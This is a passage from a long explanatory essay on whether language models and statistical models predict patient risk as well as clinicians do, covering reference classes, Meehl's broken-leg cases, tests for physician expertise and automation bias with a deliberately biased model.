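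This can be true even though, in the Boston results, o1 had its clearest lead at triage, when information was scarcest. At triage, o1 still missed the diagnosis in a third of patients, and it led because the two physicians missed more.

### Estimating risks from hospital records

Diagnosing a patient differs from estimating her probability of dying or needing intensive care. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees trained on each hospital's own records. Both kinds of model predicted whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether emergency patients in Boston would go to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers tested the language models on 1,500 patients for each task, with and without five labelled examples from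 similar patients.

| Model | AUROC, discharge | Brier score, discharge | AUROC, intensive care | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Locally trained trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

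The trees ranked patients far better. Their predicted probabilities also matched observed frequencies almost perfectly, while both language models were badly calibrated. GPT-4's Brier score was about 0.25, which is what a model would score by giving every patient a 50% chance of going home.

GPT-3.5's AUROC for intensive care is close to chance, even though its Brier score of 0.060 looks good. When an outcome is rare, a model can get a low Brier score, like a low error rate, by predicting a low risk for everyone.

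This may be partly because medical texts don't contain the numbers needed. A language model can learn from them that low blood oxygen is dangerous, but not how often one hospital sends such patients to intensive care. The Vanderbilt task was especially dependent on local data, because many of its predictors came from logs of how staff used the record software. Brodeur and colleagues also asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases for which the medical literature has reference values. It did about as well as GPT-4, and both models' estimates varied much less than those of 553 clinicians.

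The trees in Brown and colleagues' comparison were also trained on data from patients at the same hospital, an advantage they would lack in a new setting. A hospital with no labelled data would have to choose between a language model and trees trained elsewhere. The study doesn't compare those two options, and its language models are now several generations old.

Zhu and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). On tables of measurements, models trained on plenty of local data still did best. These are the AUROCs for death in hospital among Boston patients:

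| Model | Labelled patients used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCare, a neural network for health records | 8,750 | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o with its best prompt | None | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.813 |
| AdaCare | 10 | 0.800 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models can outperform conventional models when data are scarce, and suggest using them for emerging diseases. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so an AUROC of 0.86 has a margin of error of about 0.11, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the network trained on ten patients. The models also made their predictions at discharge, using data from the whole hospital stay, so they were identifying patients who had died rather than forecasting deaths.

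Language models did better with clinicians' written notes. DeepSeek-R1 used notes from the first 24 hours to predict death in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.908. The best older language model, fine-tuned on local notes, reached 0.880. The test included only 20 deaths, so the ranking is uncertain, but DeepSeek-R1 matched a locally trained model without any local training. DeepSeek-V3.1's AUROC of 0.979 on discharge summaries is much less impressive, because doctors write those summaries after the outcome is known. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased" but acknowledge that the rest of a summary can still reveal what happened.

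More information did not always help. When GPT-5 predicted readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.863 with discharge notes alone and 0.738 when the prompt also included the table of measurements. A person who weighed each piece of evidence sensibly would not usually do so much worse when given more.

Five clinicians also reviewed the reasons the best models gave for their predictions and generally rated them highly, except for readmission predictions based on notes. But in 17 of 60 false alarms, at least one reviewer found that the model had cited incorrect data or invented a condition. The paper also describes faulty reasoning as typical when a model missed a bad outcome, but it bases this on a single patient.

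Later work has not settled how language models compare with locally trained ones. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, from June 2026, calls the existing findings mixed, with some studies showing promise and others showing worse ranking and calibration than locally trained models. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, explain that the question matters for rare diseases because a model might have to learn from a few tens of patients.

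Zhu and colleagues did include one recently new disease, COVID-19, using the records of 485 patients admitted to Tongji Hospital in China during the first outbreak. A conventional tree model trained on only ten of these patients had an AUROC of 0.994, leaving language models almost no room to do better. But this task also used data from the whole stay, and laboratory results from a patient's last days can make the outcome obvious. Researchers had already published a vast amount about COVID-19 by the time developers trained the language models, so the task did not test them on an unknown disease.

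A direct test of language models' supposed advantage would need a disease that doctors first described after a model's training ended. Researchers would give the model the earliest case reports, ask it to predict the risks of patients admitted later, and compare its predictions with the patients' outcomes. They would also need to run the model without the reports to find out whether it had used them or had treated the new disease like a familiar one.

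## What do clinicians mean when they distinguish a tailored output from judgement?

Even a model that predicted well for a new disease would not satisfy every clinician, because many think judgement involves more than an accurate estimate. A urologist in Liège told Koshmanova and colleagues that "one patient is not the same as another", and gave age, other illnesses and psychology as examples. Models can already use a patient's age and other illnesses, but they rarely have much information about psychology. Other clinicians object that a percentage isn't enough to decide what to do, or that a model can't be held responsible for a mistake.

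### Who has raised these objections?

*Healthcare professionals' perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care* (Henzler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 studies with 15,325 participants. Thirteen of the studies reported a concern that AI cannot account for the diversity of patients, for complex cases or for context. Four reported the opposite expectation, that AI would help with complex cases by connecting information from several sources, and two studies reported both. These counts don't show how many clinicians hold either view, partly because the review left out survey answers that fewer than 70% of a study's participants shared. In 62 of the studies, the questions were about hypothetical uses of AI.

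Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 studies in which between 6 and 31 clinicians discussed a particular tool. Nine include the complaint that numbers cannot fully reflect a patient's complexity or individuality. In one, an American cardiologist discussed a tool that projects outcomes for patients who might receive a mechanical heart pump. The cardiologist said its figure only described historical outcomes: "But this guy is different". Two of the nine studies were about tools already in use, so inexperience with AI can't fully explain the complaint.

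*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions, held between November 2025 and February 2026. Some had used AI or similar software, while others were imagining how it might work. A consultant neurologist described judgement as combining what patients say, "what they do not say", how they look, 20 years of seeing similar patients, and a gut feeling shaped by all of this.

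### Why clinicians want help with the cases where they trust AI least

In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Three quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward. Only 47% would trust them for a patient who was getting worse, and 44% for a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

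But five clinicians who also talked through a case of septic shock wanted AI for the harder decisions. They were sceptical about using it for the first fluids and antibiotics, and more receptive to using it to choose a drug to raise blood pressure or decide whether to give steroids. Five people are too few to generalise from, but their answers are compatible with the survey. Even a trustworthy recommendation adds little to the first steps because a protocol already covers them, while a less reliable tool may still give the doctor new information for a harder decision.

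Interviews with 11 physicians and 16 patients in Liège showed the same tension. Patients expected AI to be useful in complex cases, and physicians saw its value in "gray zones" of diagnostic uncertainty, but physicians also had the least confidence in its output there. Parsons and colleagues also found that clinicians appreciated recommendations more for kinds of cases they had rarely seen, and that they considered the tools helpful on night shifts, when they didn't know the patients.

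In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed six American intensive care teams, who most wanted support with complex patients whose treatments conflicted. The researchers then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to decide how to treat four complicated sepsis patients, usually with help from experimental software. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with only one of the six doctors without the software. The software could prompt this idea merely by mentioning the drugs, so it could influence the decision without making an accurate prediction for an unusual patient. The experiment doesn't show whether diuretics were the better choice.

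### Information that isn't in the record

Clinicians often know things about a patient that the model doesn't. An intensive care physician quoted by Parsons and colleagues expected to learn one or two reliable facts at the bedside that the algorithm lacked, and thought it unfair to expect the algorithm to predict as well without them. A nurse in Jordan said she assesses pain partly by watching how a patient breathes and shifts in bed. Toma and Yusupov also mention how a patient walks in, how her breath smells and how worried her relatives look.

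This objection is about prediction, and researchers can test it. If nurses recorded how worried they were about each patient, developers could add that information to a model and measure whether its predictions improved. A model's disadvantage therefore depends on what a hospital records and may shrink as hospitals record more.

The doctor may not know the missing information either. A pharmacist in Jordan explained that patients take herbal treatments without mentioning them because they don't think of them as medicine. A doctor who doesn't ask about them is as likely as a model to overlook a dangerous interaction. Unlike a fixed formula, though, she can decide during the conversation to ask an unplanned question. However, developers have also built conversational AI systems that take a patient's history.

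Sometimes the model has more information than the doctor. Parsons and colleagues quote a junior physician who could no longer check all 35 values in a laboratory report without missing something. Other clinicians valued AI for using nursing notes they had no time to read, or for detecting slow changes from day to day.

Records can also be wrong. One clinician in the review had seen a patient's temperature entered as 20 degrees, and complained of having to check on the patient anyway. The University of Adelaide's 2024 press release about its researchers' work, *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians*, argues that a model cannot question its dataset the way clinicians learn to question what they have been taught. Developers can add a check that rejects 20 degrees, but it would accept 37 degrees entered by mistake for a patient with a fever. A nurse who touched the patient's forehead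 might notice the fever.

### What makes a risk "tailored"?

A tailored risk is the share of patients with the same recorded characteristics who had the outcome, or a model's estimate of that share. The software tested by Sivaraman and colleagues calculates this share almost directly. It uses a neural network to compare patients by their demographic details, earlier diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, and finds the 100 earlier patients who most resemble the new one. If 30 of them died, it puts the new patient's risk of death at 30%.

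Even when a model has the right information, its training data may include too few similar patients. Suppose 1,000 people enter hospital with an infection and 100 die. Forty of the 1,000 have a rare immune condition, and 12 of those 40 die. One model leaves out the condition and predicts the same risk for everybody, while another includes it.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Risk if the model ignores the condition | Risk if the model includes it |
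|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 40 | 12 | 10% | 30% |
| Without the condition | 960 | 88 | 10% | 9.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% on average | 10% on average |

Both models predict 100 deaths in total, so both are calibrated overall. But among the 40 patients with the condition, the first model predicts four deaths when there are 12. An intensive care physician interviewed by Darla and colleagues warned of this problem, saying that what is true for the majority may not apply to the minority. The problem is hard to see in the usual accuracy figures. Including the condition raises the AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.54, because 88 of the 100 people who died didn't have the condition.

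The 30% figure is more relevant to a patient with the condition, but less precise. With 12 deaths among 40 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. For the whole group of 1,000, it runs from about 8% to 12%. A hospital could narrow the wider interval by collecting more cases. With 1,200 deaths among 4,000 such patients, it would run from 29% to 31%.

Software that always used 100 similar patients would give a lower figure here. Only 40 patients have the condition, so at least 60 of the 100 would not. Even if the software found all 40, and the other 60 died at the usual rate, it would estimate the new patient's risk at about 17.5%. The output would look tailored, but most of the patients used to calculate it would lack the characteristic that matters most.

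### Which patients count as similar?

Every patient belongs to many groups with different death rates. Suppose a woman with the immune condition was also very fit before her infection. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 were very fit, and 10 of them died. Her risk is 30% if we compare her with patients who share her condition and 5% if we compare her with those who share her fitness. Both frequencies are correct. The group whose outcome frequency is used as a patient's risk is called a reference class, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

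There may be too few patients who share both characteristics to estimate her risk from them alone. If there were only three and all of them survived, the 95% interval for the group's risk of death would run from 0 to 56%, which is almost useless. Matching on her age, sex and blood pressure as well would soon leave nobody in the group but her.

Models avoid this by using data from patients who match her only in part. A logistic regression fitted to these 1,000 patients would estimate her risk at about 17%. It assumes that being fit reduces the odds of death by the same proportion whether or not a patient has the immune condition. If fitness doesn't protect people with the condition, her risk is closer to 30%, and three patients are too few to show which is true.

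One clinician in the studies reviewed by Parsons and colleagues said that similarity between patients is not straightforward and that clinicians need to know how a tool defines it. Clinicians in the same study wanted to choose the definition themselves. Their choice might reflect useful medical knowledge, but it could also let them pick the group of patients that confirms what they already believe.

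The cardiologist's remark that "this guy is different" has the same problem. Every patient is different, so the remark affects a prediction only if the difference makes the outcome more or less likely. The cardiologist might have seen similar patients do well, which would be evidence from another, probably much smaller, reference class. Or the cardiologist might know how some feature of the patient's heart affects the pump. That causal knowledge can justify a different prediction even if no earlier patient had the feature.

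### A probability is not a decision

An emergency physician quoted by Parsons et al. said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis risk score because it didn't help with "what we do next". The clinicians in the review generally found percentages useful for deciding which patient to see first, but harder to use when deciding how to treat an individual patient. This objection applies even to accurate predictions, because a doctor can know that a patient's risk is 30% and still be unsure what to do.

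To turn a risk into a decision, the doctor also needs to know what each option would achieve. Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths from the infection, but its side effects kill 4 in every 100 patients who receive it. Among 100 patients with a 10% risk of dying from the infection, the treatment prevents 2.5 deaths and causes 4. If their risk is 30%, it prevents 7.5 and causes 4. The treatment prevents more deaths than it causes when the risk is above 16%.

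A doctor who relied on the model that ignores the immune condition would therefore withhold a treatment that would probably help. With the other model, the decision is fairly clear, because the whole interval from 18% to 45% is above the 16% threshold. The very fit woman is a harder case, since her estimate of 17% is barely above the threshold and depends on an assumption about fitness.

Some tools recommend an action instead of giving a probability. Clinicians in the review generally responded well to specific advice about doses or tests, but less well when the advice made no clinical sense. One intensive care physician compared a tiny recommended dose of fluid to sprinkling water on the patient. As a middle course, a delirium tool in Austria switched from percentages to three levels of risk soon after it was introduced. The levels are easier to act on, but someone still has to set the cutoffs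 between them, which depend on the benefits and harms of acting.

### Responsibility and the patient's wishes

The patient may also value the options differently from her doctor. The calculation above counts only deaths, but she might refuse a treatment that offers a small gain in survival but requires months in hospital, while another patient with the same 30% risk might accept it. A pharmacist interviewed by Abu Assab and colleagues welcomed software that flags a possible interaction between two drugs, but would not let it decide whether to stop one of them or accept the risk "given the patient's priorities", because the software had not seen the patient or spoken to the family.

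Software could account for a patient's priorities if somebody entered them. However, patients often work out what they want while discussing the options, so a form completed beforehand may not capture it. A doctor doesn't know what a patient wants either unless she asks, however experienced she is.

Responsibility is a separate matter. A psychiatrist in Jordan expected to be liable for harm caused by following an AI recommendation, and did not know whether the hospital or the software company would share the blame. A cardiologist there pointed out that a doctor who rejects the recommendation will also have to explain why if the patient does badly. Patients in Liège also wanted a person to be answerable, and one told Koshmanova and colleagues, "There has to be a physician behind it".

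Even perfect accuracy in a model would not settle who should answer for a mistake. Being responsible also doesn't make a doctor's estimate more accurate, and it may lead her to ignore a good estimate from a model. Many participants in Jordan said that without clear rules on liability, they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended.

### Can population data settle an individual case?

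Toma and Yusupov give the most general argument for distinguishing a model's output from a doctor's judgement. They imagine a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. When it flags a patient, her doctor can't tell from these figures whether she has pneumonia. They argue that even an accurate probability for her lacks the categorical certainty a diagnosis often needs, and that larger datasets won't change this. In their view, the doctor has to use clinical judgement to get from the probability to a diagnosis.

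Clinicians are right that a probability doesn't settle an individual case. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the program flags 95 of them and 90 of the other 900, so a flagged patient has a 51% chance of having it. Testing the program on a million more patients would make the 51% more precise without showing whether a particular flagged patient has pneumonia. Similarly, a larger study of the rare immune condition would narrow the interval around 30%, but it wouldn't show which patients will die.

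More information about the patient can narrow the gap, though. Suppose she has a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently of the first. If it is also positive, her chance of pneumonia rises to 91%. Doctors work in much the same way. Toma and Yusupov describe diagnosis as repeatedly gathering evidence and testing hypotheses. A doctor knows what a test result means largely because researchers have compared such results with other patients' diagnoses, so what Toma and Yusupov call bridging the gap consists partly of using more population data.

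Doctors also draw on their experience, which they describe as subconscious pattern recognition developed over years. But that experience comes from other patients too. The neurologist in Jordan included 20 years of similar patients when describing judgement. If a doctor has treated five people with the rare immune condition and two died, the death rate she has observed is 40%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 77%. Her memory may also give too much weight to recent cases, a bias that Parsons and colleagues found in several studies. Her memories of five patients can't settle what will happen to the next one any more than data on 40 patients can.

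A doctor may have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before she knows if the patient has pneumonia. When she treats a patient with a 51% chance of the disease, she turns a probability into a yes or no, as a program can by applying a threshold. Her decision may be better than the program's because she has weighed the patient's wishes or the danger of waiting, but it doesn't make the diagnosis any more certain.

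The argument also applies differently to diagnosis and prognosis. A patient either has pneumonia now or doesn't, and a doctor can sometimes find out with a better test. Nobody can yet observe whether the patient will be alive in a year, so an honest answer from a doctor or a model has to be a probability. Toma and Yusupov themselves recommend that developers concentrate on prognosis, where they think statistical models are more useful.

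Doctors can still have an advantage with an individual patient when they have relevant information that the model doesn't include. If a doctor notices the immune condition and raises the first model's estimate from 10% to 30%, she is using judgement and also tailoring the risk to a more suitable group of patients. Researchers can compare her estimates with what happens to her patients, just as they do with a model's.

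## Do clinicians predict better than models when a patient is unusual?

A doctor may raise a patient's estimated risk because she has noticed a condition that the model leaves out. The American psychologist Paul Meehl described this kind of correction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, even if it is usually excellent and nobody has data on how often people with new fractures go to the cinema. A rare, decisive fact that a person can see but the formula doesn't include is called a broken-leg case.

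The cardiologist who said "this guy is different" about a heart pump patient was claiming to have found a "broken leg", an exception that justifies overruling the model. Meehl agreed that such exceptions exist. But in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

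Broken-leg cases differ from out-of-distribution cases. In Meehl's example, the professor's recorded inputs are ordinary, but the formula's inputs don't include the decisive fact, his broken leg. An out-of-distribution patient has recorded characteristics that are rare or absent in the training data, and her doctor may have no extra information about her. Meehl's example therefore gives a reason to expect people to predict better than models only in broken-leg cases.

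### How often does an override have to be right?

Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 100 patients will get worse, and it is right about 80 of them. A doctor reverses its prediction for ten patients.

| Overrides that are right | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 74 |
| 5 of 10 | 80 |
| 7 of 10 | 84 |

The first row shows her result if she chose the ten patients at random, since the formula is wrong for one patient in five. To improve on the formula, she has to choose patients for whom it is wrong more than half the time.

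It is hard for a doctor to improve on a formula by overriding it when real exceptions are rare. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a decisive fact that makes the formula wrong, and the formula is right about 80% of the other 990. The doctor spots nine of the ten exceptions and corrects those predictions. She also believes she sees a decisive fact in 50 of the other patients, about 5% of them. Overriding the formula for these 50 corrects 10 wrong predictions but changes 40 correct ones to wrong. The formula alone would have been right about 792 patients, and with her overrides the total falls to 771. Even though she catches nearly all the real exceptions, she would improve on the formula only if she saw false ones in fewer than 15 of the 990 patients.

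The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If sending home a patient who then bleeds to death is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, a doctor can justify overrides that are usually wrong, as long as they all err on the side of caution.

### Seventy years of comparisons

By 1954 about 20 studies had compared formulas with clinicians' informal judgement, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl counted close to 100 such studies, with almost the same result.

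Two studies directly tested what happens when clinicians can override a formula. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to distinguish psychosis from neurosis using patients' answers to a personality questionnaire. On 861 patients from seven psychiatric settings, the judges were right 62% of the time on average, while a rule that added three scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. Goldberg then showed some judges the rule's answer for each patient. They improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule. In the other study, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction correctly diagnosed 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians correctly diagnosed 58% without the formula's answer and 75% with it, which was still eight percentage points below the formula alone.

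*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known review, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the patient, even though an interview is where one would expect them to notice unusual facts that a formula leaves out. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

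These studies compared how well clinicians and formulas combine information. A formula can include a clinician's impressions, such as a therapist's rating of how likely a client is to attempt suicide, so the results don't show that clinicians' observations are worthless.

They also say little about unusual patients. A fair comparison tests the formula on people who did not help to build it, but those people usually belong to the population it was built for. Goldberg's seven settings were a broader test than most. And an average over all patients can hide a large advantage among a few of them, as these invented figures show:

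| Patients | Number | Formula correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 80% | 76% |
| Unusual | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 76% |

A study that reported only the last row would count as evidence that the formula predicts better, even though the doctor does much better with unusual patients.

Newer studies have the same limitation. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, a gradient-boosted model scored 79 out of 100 for predicting which very small newborns would grow poorly. The clinicians' median score was 52 and their best was 60. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* gives clinicians a better chance to use what they know. Its model ran in a live health system and predicted whether genetic sequencing would find a harmful mutation. The model had an AUROC of 0.77,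 compared with 0.78 for the haematologists who ordered the tests and 0.72 for independent ones. The haematologists could read notes and pathology reports that the model lacked, and those who ordered the tests had met the patients. This extra information did not give them a large advantage, though with margins of error of about 0.1, the study can't rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compared a model with a panel of six clinicians. The model first learned from the records of American adults, and researchers then fine-tuned it at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. It predicted more accurately than the panel whether each of 50 children would stay longer than three days. A model should recover its accuracy in a new setting when it can learn from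 known outcomes there, as this one did. The comparison doesn't show how the model would have done against the clinicians before fine-tuning.

Researchers often compare models with clinicians. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer models tested on outside data, found such comparisons in 40 of 56 studies, involving 499 professionals. But the quality of this research is a concern. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a review of studies reporting that deep-learning models matched or beat clinicians. Few of those studies followed patients forward in time, and even fewer were randomised.

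None of the comparisons described here set out to test doctors and a model on patients unlike those in the training data. Such a study would have to group patients by how unusual their records are and compare the doctors' predictions with the model's in each group. It would also have to be large. If 5% of patients counted as unusual and 10% of those had the outcome, researchers would need 20,000 patients to observe 100 outcomes among the unusual ones.

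### Do doctors know something that the score doesn't?

A doctor can be less accurate than a model overall and still have information that would improve the model's predictions. She might notice a broken leg in one patient and make careless errors in ten others, so comparing her overall accuracy with the model's would not show that she had useful information about the first patient.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such information, called ExpertTest, and applies it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide which patients to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps with this decision by combining nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines allow patients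 who score 0 or 1 to go home.

The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. Per 1,000 patients, the results come to roughly this:

| Who decides | Admitted, of 420 with an adverse outcome | Admitted, of 580 without one | Correct decisions |
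|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 416 | 441 | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 412 | 389 | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 307 | 93 | 79% |

Using the usual threshold would have avoided about 50 unnecessary admissions but missed about four more patients who needed care. Using a threshold of 7 would give the most correct decisions but send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, so few doctors would accept it.

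The score therefore performs about as well as the physicians, or better. ExpertTest asks whether their decisions nevertheless contain something that the nine inputs don't:

1. Find pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs.
2. Count the physicians' errors among these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the two decisions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times, and calculate how often the shuffled decisions are at least as good as the real ones.

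If the physicians used only the nine inputs, or if anything else they used was irrelevant, it wouldn't matter which of two patients with identical inputs received which decision. Shuffling the decisions would then reduce errors about as often as it increased them.

In most pairs, a swap changes nothing because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the 1,000 identical pairs, 44 were informative, meaning that the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. The physicians admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs and the wrong one in two. If they had been guessing, they would have done that well about once in 18 billion attempts.

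The test doesn't show what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues suggest they may have known that some patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, and a patient's record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask. A patient with an ordinary score who takes a blood thinner is a good medical equivalent of the professor with the broken leg.

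The result applies only to models that use the same nine inputs, however complex the models are. A hospital record contains far more than nine facts, and a model that also used the medication list might capture some of what the physicians knew. The decision to admit a patient can also affect the outcome. A patient in hospital can get an urgent procedure more easily than one who has to come back from home, so admitting someone may help make the prediction of an adverse outcome come true. The researchers argue that this effect is small because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, but they acknowledge that the method does not account for predictions that influence outcomes.

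The method also works worst for unusual patients. A patient with a unique combination of inputs has no identical match, so the strictest version of the test excludes her. When the researchers paired as many patients as possible, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly. The 42 successes are evidence that physicians can distinguish between patients who look the same in the data, but not that they predict well for patients with unusual measurements.

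### When two predictions are better than one

A hospital can use this kind of knowledge without letting doctors overrule the model whenever they like. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first sorts patients into groups within which no model of a chosen type can separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients. In each group, the method then uses data from past patients to measure how well doctors' decisions predict the outcome, and adjusts the risk estimates accordingly.

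In an invented example, no available model can distinguish between 100 patients, 30 of whom have the outcome, so a model can do no better than give each of them a risk of 30%. Their doctors admit 50 of the patients, and 25 of these have the outcome, compared with 5 of the 50 they send home. The new procedure gives the admitted patients a risk of 50% and the others a risk of 10%, which improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. If the doctors had admitted patients at random, both groups would have kept a risk of about 30%, so using the doctors' decisions would not have made the predictions worse.

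Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctors' predictions and the outcomes, apart from a small error that depends on how well the grouping works. Covariance measures how much two things vary together. In the example, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, which equals the fall in the Brier score.

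The procedure uses past patients to estimate how much to trust the doctors, which is difficult for small groups. Among 2,893 of the bleeding patients, there were 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, most of them shared by only a handful of patients. Alur and colleagues therefore used simple decision trees to merge the combinations into seven large groups. This makes the estimates reliable, but a patient with a rare combination is grouped with many people who are not much like her.

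Doctors can also improve predictions when they see exactly what the model sees. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with several algorithms that read chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms on average, but their readings improved the predictions for one group, nearly 30% of patients, whom the algorithms could not tell apart. The radiologists had only the X-ray, so the improvement came from reading the image differently.

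*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* comes closer to the question of unusual patients. It compared physicians with a model on chest X-rays that might show acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The model was more accurate on easier X-rays and the physicians on difficult ones. Each also tended to be right when the other's reading was uncertain. Accuracy was highest when the model read every X-ray first and physicians read those on which its result was uncertain.

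This supports the clinicians' view that they are needed most in hard cases. But a difficult X-ray isn't necessarily unusual, since a common disease can leave faint signs in a typical patient. A model can also make a wrong prediction with high confidence on an unusual X-ray, and under this arrangement a doctor would then never see that X-ray.

Designers can also give staff and software different information. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where the agency gave its algorithm a family's history but no explicit information about the current concern. Staff and algorithm complemented each other, and the study suggests that this choice may have been one reason. Staff knew which information the algorithm lacked, so they had a basis for deciding when to disagree with it. A doctor using a hospital model with hundreds of inputs may not have that basis, because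 she can't easily tell whether the model already takes into account the fact that worries her.

Some models use clinicians' suspicions as an input. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, used antibiotic orders. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes measuring how much accuracy such orders add to the model's other inputs, and then how much the model's output adds to what the clinician has already concluded. Some orders are routine and don't reflect concern, but a model that relies heavily on orders may appear as accurate as doctors while repeating their opinions. If so, it will be wrong about an unusual patient whenever the doctors are.

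### When the model is wrong

The broken-leg argument works only if a clinician who has the decisive fact acts on it when the model disagrees. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

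Each clinician judged two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would see explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
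| No model | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. If these effects carried over to everyday practice, a model would do more harm than good once it was this badly wrong for about a fifth of patients. Explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have helped at all.

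The explanations often made it obvious that something was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions that some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the cause of respiratory failure. The clinicians had everything they needed to diagnose these patients, and would have diagnosed more of them correctly without the model. Doctors call this automation bias, which *From Algorithm to Bedside* defines as deferring to an algorithm even when your own judgement would have been correct.

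Clinicians may trust a model more when reading case descriptions in a survey than they would at work, where they would learn over months that it is unreliable for very old patients. When a hospital's patients have just changed, clinicians have not had time to learn where the model fails, and its past success would encourage them to trust it when they should trust it less.

Explanations have also added little when the model was helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The second increase could be due to chance.

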